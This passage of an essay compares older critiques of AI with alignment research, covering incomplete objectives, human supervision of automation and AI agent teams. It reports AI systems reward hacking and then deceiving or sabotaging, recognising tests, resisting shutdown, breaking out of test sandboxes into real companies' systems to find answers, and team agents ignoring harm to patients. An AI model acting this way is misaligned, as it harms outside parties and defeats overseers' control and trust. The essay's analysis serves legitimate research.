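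Smith also blamed part of the problem on computers' lack of common sense. People can rely on contracts with gaps because both sides know, for instance, that a refrigerator shouldn't throw things. A current language model would get this right too, and if asked, would very probably answer that a database has to store its data. So the agent that cheated may have understood what people wanted, but the score rewarded something else. More common sense would have helped at Thule, but it helps little here unless the system uses it even when doing so lowers its score.

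Smith's remedy has held up better than his diagnosis of common sense. He thought people should come to trust a program by using it where it is meant to work, in settings where its failures can be tolerated, and that a proof adds extra assurance at best. Krentsel and colleagues likewise want companies to release AI-written software to a few users first, watch for failures and revise the requirements. They warn that adding AI reviewers will not solve the problem if the reviewers all rely on the same incomplete requirements. They also accept, much as Ladkin did, that engineers can close both gaps for a narrow task such as adding two eight-bit numbers.

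### Incomplete plans and tired supervisors

People who compare the old critiques with alignment often think first of Suchman's claim that a plan never fully determines what someone does. An objective, like a plan, is a short statement about a complicated world, and nobody can list everything it should cover. To that extent, Suchman and alignment researchers describe the same difficulty.

But Suchman was explaining how people act, and her photocopier failed because it followed a plan and could not detect what its users were doing. The agent could adapt to its circumstances, and the key-value store still failed because the agent adapted so well to the test. Suchman's Trukese navigator, who steers by responding to the wind and waves, could also sail skillfully to the wrong island. Her argument explains why competent action requires more than a fixed plan, but an incomplete objective can cause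 trouble even when the action is highly competent. She therefore anticipated the incompleteness but not how it does harm.

Another alignment problem is how people can supervise systems that work faster than they do or know more. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described much of this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Her argument goes roughly as follows:

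1. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person.
2. They leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
3. The person gets little practice at the job, so her skill declines.
4. She also finds it hard to stay alert, since even a motivated person cannot watch for long when almost nothing happens.
5. When the machine does fail, the situation is likely to be unusual and to need more skill than ordinary work did.
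6. If the machine decides faster than she can, or weighs more information, she cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Someone who spends her days approving code written by AI agents is in much the same position. She writes less code, nearly everything she checks is fine, and the rare serious flaw is likely to be difficult even for an experienced programmer.

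Bainbridge therefore anticipated the human half of the supervision problem. The newer half is that a model trained on its supervisors' approval may learn to produce work that looks right to them, including work with faults they are unlikely to notice. A chemical plant's controller could mislead its operator by accident, but nobody had trained it to win her approval. Bainbridge worked in human factors, the study of how people perform with machines, so her foresight is not evidence that science studies anticipated the problem.

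Smith came closer to her subject than the other critics did. He pointed out that designers can prove more about a system if they exclude people from it, because they cannot prove what people will do, but that people then cannot correct the system's mistakes. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant was designed to give its operators plenty of chances to intervene, but in 1979 they intervened wrongly. Even overriding a mistake may depend on luck. Smith reports that when people first realised that the moonrise had caused the warning at Thule, an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

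### What the critics did not foresee

Three alignment problems seem to have no real counterpart in the older critiques.

The first is that a system can learn a goal that differs from the one its developers specified, even if the specification was correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a simple video game. They trained a program by rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin.

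A defender of Smith could say that the training levels were a poor model of the game, and Smith's argument explains why a high score in training failed to reveal the problem. But Smith assumed that people write down what a program is supposed to do, in rules that someone could inspect. He did not consider that a program might competently pursue a goal nobody wrote when it is put in new surroundings. Experiments with language models suggest that this can matter well beyond games. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage other work. Such cheating, known as reward hacking, can thus change what a system does even on tasks that were scored correctly.

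The second problem is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Smith and Parnas distrusted tests because nobody can stage a realistic nuclear war. But the missile-warning program would have treated the moon the same way whether or not an inspector was watching. Since 2024, developers and outside evaluators have found that some language models write in their reasoning that a situation is probably a test, and that this can affect how they behave. Making a test more thorough may not help if the model can still recognise it. Sociologists have long known that people act differently when they are watched, but the critics do not seem to have applied this to programs.

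Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. In three runs, the models reached the internet through a badly configured test environment, entered the systems of three real organisations, and carried on as though these were part of the exercise. Such cases were rare in the review, but they show that a model's actions in a supposed test can affect people outside it.

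The third problem is common instrumental goals. Omohundro argued that systems with very different objectives will tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The critics had little reason to consider this, since most of them doubted that "goal" was a good description of anything inside a program. There is now some evidence for Omohundro's argument. In 2025 experiments, some language models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they had finished a set of tasks.

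A more serious case extended beyond a laboratory exercise. In July 2026 an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Krentsel and colleagues recount that it exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Its objective did not mention access to another company's computers, but such access was useful for getting a better score.

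This is weaker evidence for a general tendency than it may seem, because the test was about breaking into computers and the evaluators had reduced the model's safeguards. Independent analysts also pointed to ordinary security failures, such as an open route to the internet and credentials within the model's reach. A critic in Suchman's tradition would have been quick to ask who had left the route open, but she would have had no particular reason to expect the model to use it. Omohundro's argument gives such a reason.

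### A verdict on each problem

| Alignment problem | Closest older argument | Did it identify the same cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification leaves out part of what people want | Smith's factoring program and refrigerator | Yes, but not that stronger search makes it worse |
| Training or test conditions differ from the world | Smith on the moon at Thule | Yes |
| People disagree about whose intentions count | Smith's chain from the president to the technician | Yes, though he offered no answer |
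| No stated objective covers every situation | Suchman on plans | Partly: she explained rigid action, not competent pursuit of the wrong thing |
| People cannot supervise a very capable system | Bainbridge, from outside science studies; Smith on overrides | Partly: the limits of the supervisor, not work that is trained to look right |
| The system learns a different goal from the one specified | None, although Smith explains why tests may miss it | No |
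| The system behaves differently under test | None | No |
| Different objectives lead to the same instrumental goals | None among the critics | No |

The three clearest successes all belong to Smith, who reached them through logic and programming, without fieldwork or a theory of society. Wiener had anticipated the main one in 1960, when he warned that a machine's purpose might differ from what people really want. Krentsel and colleagues also trace the difficulty to several other fields, including economists' work on contracts that cannot cover every contingency. They also cite work by John McCarthy, CPSR's opponent over Star Wars, on the "qualification problem", the difficulty of stating every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended result.

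## Did alignment researchers lose anything by ignoring the critiques?

Smith published his argument about specifications in 1985, and alignment researchers later worked out much of it for themselves. They lost something by not reading it sooner only if it would have led them to run a different experiment, build a different system or notice a danger earlier, and if they did not get the same help from another field.

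The most likely losses are field studies of how people oversee machines, attention to who sets an objective and to organisations and power, and suspicion of tests that have little to do with how people use a system.

### Watching people supervise

Alignment researchers knew early on that supervision would be hard. Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning philosophers' worries into a technical research agenda. One of the five problems it lists is "scalable oversight", or supervising a system whose work is too extensive or difficult for people to check in full.

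Suchman would probably have begun by filming someone trying to oversee an AI system. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found little research of this kind on the AI agents that now write software. Most work on oversight was conceptual or used artificial checking tasks. They interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers began overseeing an agent before it did anything, by configuring it and planning the job with it. They also watched it work and reviewed the result. Reviewing an agent's code was difficult, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

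Later in the year, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) showed experimentally how this shortcut can fail. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. People readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects and remained confident, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem or misread evidence that did. Suchman's photocopier users made a similar mistake when they took each new instruction as a sign that they had followed the last one.

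Dissanayake and colleagues start from Bainbridge's work on automation and the research that followed it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports oversight experiments with human participants, also draws on studies of people who trust automated advice too much. Alignment researchers could therefore learn that supervisors become complacent without reading Suchman. Her work could have encouraged them to watch supervisors on the job, which would have shown them the shortcuts people take. For example, a company that knew its customers treated passing tests as a guarantee could have made its agent list what the tests did not cover.

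This was a real loss, but probably a short one. Nobody could have studied how people supervise coding agents before companies used them, so the delay was at most a few years. Some of the gap remains. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which participants helped design oversight tools, a method related to Scandinavian participatory design, but it still describes the design of the overseer's own job as an overlooked part of the problem.

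### Who sets the objective?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, used contract law and economics to study the objectives people give AI systems. A contract can never cover everything that might happen, because people cannot foresee it all, describe it all or afford to write it all down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought the same was true of the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. For instance, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. They concluded that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

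They then asked why incomplete contracts work for people. Suppose a customer hires someone to carry boxes across a room and later puts a vase in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the mover walks around it. She knows the customer could charge her for the damage, she might lose future work, and she would feel bad. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has nothing to fill the gap, so it knocks the vase over.

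This is close to what Suchman said about plans and Smith about refrigerators, but the article cites none of the nine critics. It cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who told economists in 1985 that contracts depend on the society around them. Alignment researchers therefore got a sociological idea through economics, without reading the sociologists who wrote about AI.

Economics also gave alignment researchers an idea they could use in a design. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had shown that a strong reward for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less teaching of creative thinking, so a flat salary can be better. Similarly, the agent that stopped storing data in its key-value store was strongly rewarded for speed. A weaker reward for speed might have made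 it less likely to cheat, and a developer could have tried that within a day. Suchman's and Collins's work would not have led to such a specific change.

A few people close to alignment research did draw on the critics' work. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) credited Agre's "critical technical practice" and the Scandinavian tradition, and an earlier version from 2019 had already cited Agre. Gilbert worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also had posts.

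The most useful distinction Dobbe and colleagues draw is between not knowing what people want and people not having decided. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed that a machine should begin unsure of human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. This works if there is a preference to learn. But suppose a town is divided over whether delivery robots may use the pavement. A robot can observe where people walk, but it cannot learn the town's preference, because there isn't one until the residents have argued about it and settled on a rule. They therefore wanted developers to give the people affected a way to object both before the system's objective was fixed and after the system was in use.

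They call their framework conceptual and do not test whether it makes systems safer. They also do not share the critics' doubts about machines. In their view, much technical research had already moved beyond the old critiques, since programs now learn by coping with their surroundings, as Dreyfus said an intelligent being must. They kept the older questions about whom a system should serve. Smith had asked one of those questions in 1985, when he traced the chain of intentions from the president to the technician. If more alignment researchers had read him, they might have spent less of the 2010s writing as though "human preferences" were a single thing that a machine could find.

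### Organisations and power

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a broader complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that the technical agenda of AI safety could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. That November, a meeting at Stanford brought together safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Afterwards, the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported Lazar's view that setting goals such as "safety" requires an understanding of incentives and power as well as deep technical work.

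AI-risk writers were already moving in this direction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a catastrophe that needs no rebellious machine:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy.
2. These institutions also serve people because they cannot run without human work and thought.
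3. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will lose the influence that came from being needed.
4. Institutions may then drift away from what people want, even if each AI system does what its owner asks.
5. A remedy in one place can add to the problem in another. If a state taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, for example, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend heavily on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

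Competition makes the drift hard to stop, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens and an STS journal article on how far technology determines history, but none of the nine critics. The critics probably would not have helped with the main argument. Since the 1980s they had asked who pays for AI and who benefits from it, but the argument's third step requires machines that can replace most human work, and few of the critics expected anyone to build them.

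The critiques might have helped alignment researchers think about how people would respond to very powerful AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accepts that recent scenarios of AI disaster are more realistic than older ones because they include politics and culture, but he thinks they use social science superficially. In his reading, every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historians and sociologists of technology know many cases in which people fought over a technology, changed it or refused it. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI will be enough to cause upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

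The complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that the resisters would eventually lose out to competitors. But this is a claim about how strikes, elections and bans turn out, and the history of technology offers a great deal of evidence on that. If AI-risk writers had known this literature, they would have had to defend the claim in more detail. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed either, only listing ways people might push back without estimating how strong each one is.

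### Nine agents and one hospital

The best evidence that AI researchers should pay attention to organisations comes from an experiment on teams of AI agents, with no human participants. Companies have begun to assign large jobs to such teams. Earlier in 2026, researchers found that a team could behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tried to find out why in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026).

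In their first task, the agents had to write a program that decides from hospital records whether to treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost to $1,000. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it discharged everybody else, the average cost would be $1,445.

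In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. The safety goal was to include almost no misinformation, and the business goal was to attract five million views. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents again had to choose between the two goals.

In one arrangement, a single agent did each task. In the other, a manager agent divided the task into eight parts and gave them to eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models from Anthropic. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

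| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, so the scores mainly reflect which goal the agents favoured rather than how well they could write programs.

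Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often than single agents. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

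That analysis may be biased towards finding good conduct in the runs that ended well, because the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring a quotation as evidence for each judgement. The same three behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

The comparison of remedies is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured what happened. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy added a document in which the manager stated the safety requirements for the whole system. A similar combination worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for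 unethical clients. All the models came from one company, so other companies' models may behave differently.

The idea for this experiment came from social science. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who found in 1968 that people who heard a stranger having a seizure were less likely to get help if they thought others could hear it too. They also cite Diane Vaughan's sociological study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, published in 1996, the same year as Edwards's *The Closed World*. They cite none of the critics of AI. The nearest older work on computing was probably Nissenbaum's. She had warned in the 1990s that when many people build a system, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible.

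An alignment researcher who knew this literature could have predicted that agents in teams would leave problems to one another. But the prediction had no use until teams of agents existed, and researchers found a likely cause within months of measuring the gap, so not knowing the critics' work delayed them very little here.

### Tests, and the cost of studying people

*Aligning AI Teams* also illustrates the fourth possible loss. Testing Mythos Preview alone on the sepsis task would have given no warning of how a team of the same agents would behave. Parnas and Suchman both distrusted tests that left out the conditions of use, and a reader of either would have asked early on whether researchers can learn anything about a team by testing a single agent.

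In *Measuring the Machine*, a thesis on AI evaluation, Rebecca Johnson (2026) objects that standard benchmarks treat a model as an isolated predictor. She wants evaluators to study how the model, its users and the institutions around them interact. In one of her examples, a 2022 Google model gave inconsistent answers about family, depending on whether it was asked how "important" or how "unimportant" family was. Opinion pollsters have known about such wording effects for decades, so in this case alignment researchers could have learned as much from pollsters as from the critics.

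*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) helps to explain why researchers still do so little work with people. The team surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Every group valued research with human participants more than it practised it. The researchers rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated lack of money 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and uncertainty about methods 1.6. One interviewee had abandoned a $300,000 study after losing a grant, and another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

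Attitudes mattered as well. Technical researchers collaborated least with other fields. They still rated human methods as more useful than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin than sociotechnical researchers did. One student hid an interest in social questions inside a seemingly ordinary AI doctorate because the adviser cared about benchmarks. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Forsythe would have recognised this from her fieldwork in AI laboratories.

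The interviewees were recruited mainly through one conference, and people who dislike research with human participants probably did not volunteer, so resistance to it may be stronger than the interviews indicate. Even so, the results suggest that knowing the critics' work would have removed only some of the obstacles, since researchers would still have needed time, money and participants.

Respondents also thought human methods had less of an advantage for future dangers than for current ones. This is partly reasonable, because researchers cannot interview users of systems that do not exist yet.

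### The case that little was lost

In the alignment researchers' defence, the critics offered few methods anyone could implement. Developers now train models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and no critic had proposed anything like it. Participatory design came closest to a usable method, but it was hard to apply to products with millions of users.

The defender can also argue that the critics would have discouraged the work, since a student who believed Collins in 1995 would have seen little reason to study how to control capable machines. This can't be tested directly, but hardly any of the critics took up the problem themselves, as one would expect if the argument were right.

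Safety research is also broader than people often suppose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found studies of many kinds of risk at every stage of a system's life. It presents the field as part of a longer tradition of making technology safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by contrast, argues that the International AI Safety Report, a review written to inform governments, partly acknowledges social causes of risk but then treats safety as a technical problem. It also offers the forgiving explanation that new technologies have often taken decades to acquire good safety practices.

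The point about discouragement is strong only if the reader would have accepted everything the critics said. A reader can copy Suchman's way of watching people at work without sharing her view of what machines can do, and Dobbe and colleagues used Agre selectively in this way. Alignment researchers were right to reject the doubts about capability, but they had no equally good reason to ignore the fieldwork. They lost little by ignoring it while capable machines were hypothetical, but they lost more once companies began selling agents that people had to supervise.

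### What did the critics lose?

The critics had less to lose at first, since time spent on AI risk in 1985 would have meant less time for CPSR's campaigns.

But the critics who cared most about power missed a useful argument about how workers lose bargaining power when employers no longer need them. In the 1980s, Scandinavian unions could influence technology because employers needed printers and typographers. If an employer can run the presses without these workers, their seats on design committees give them much less influence, and they can't gain any by striking. Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to voters and taxpayers. The critics were well placed to make it decades earlier, because they understood workplace bargaining much better than most AI-risk writers did, but they would have had to ask what would happen if the machines worked.

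The critics' successors may also have lost influence. Lazar and Nelson observed in 2023 that people worried about advanced AI were turning to AI safety for answers, and that Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce. One expert Bo and colleagues interviewed said that safety groups "have money and presence" at the conference where the two sides now meet. Critics who had engaged earlier might not have received any of that money, but they would have had a better claim to help decide what "safety" meant. Another interviewee thought social scientists should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

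Ignoring AI risk also leaves a gap in the critics' best method. In the silent-defect experiment, the researchers decided in advance which defects the agent would introduce. An agent trained to win its supervisor's approval might leave in defects she tends to overlook. Someone filming the supervisor, as Suchman filmed the photocopier's users, would need to record much more than Suchman did about what the machine can detect, such as which files she opens and which tests she always runs.
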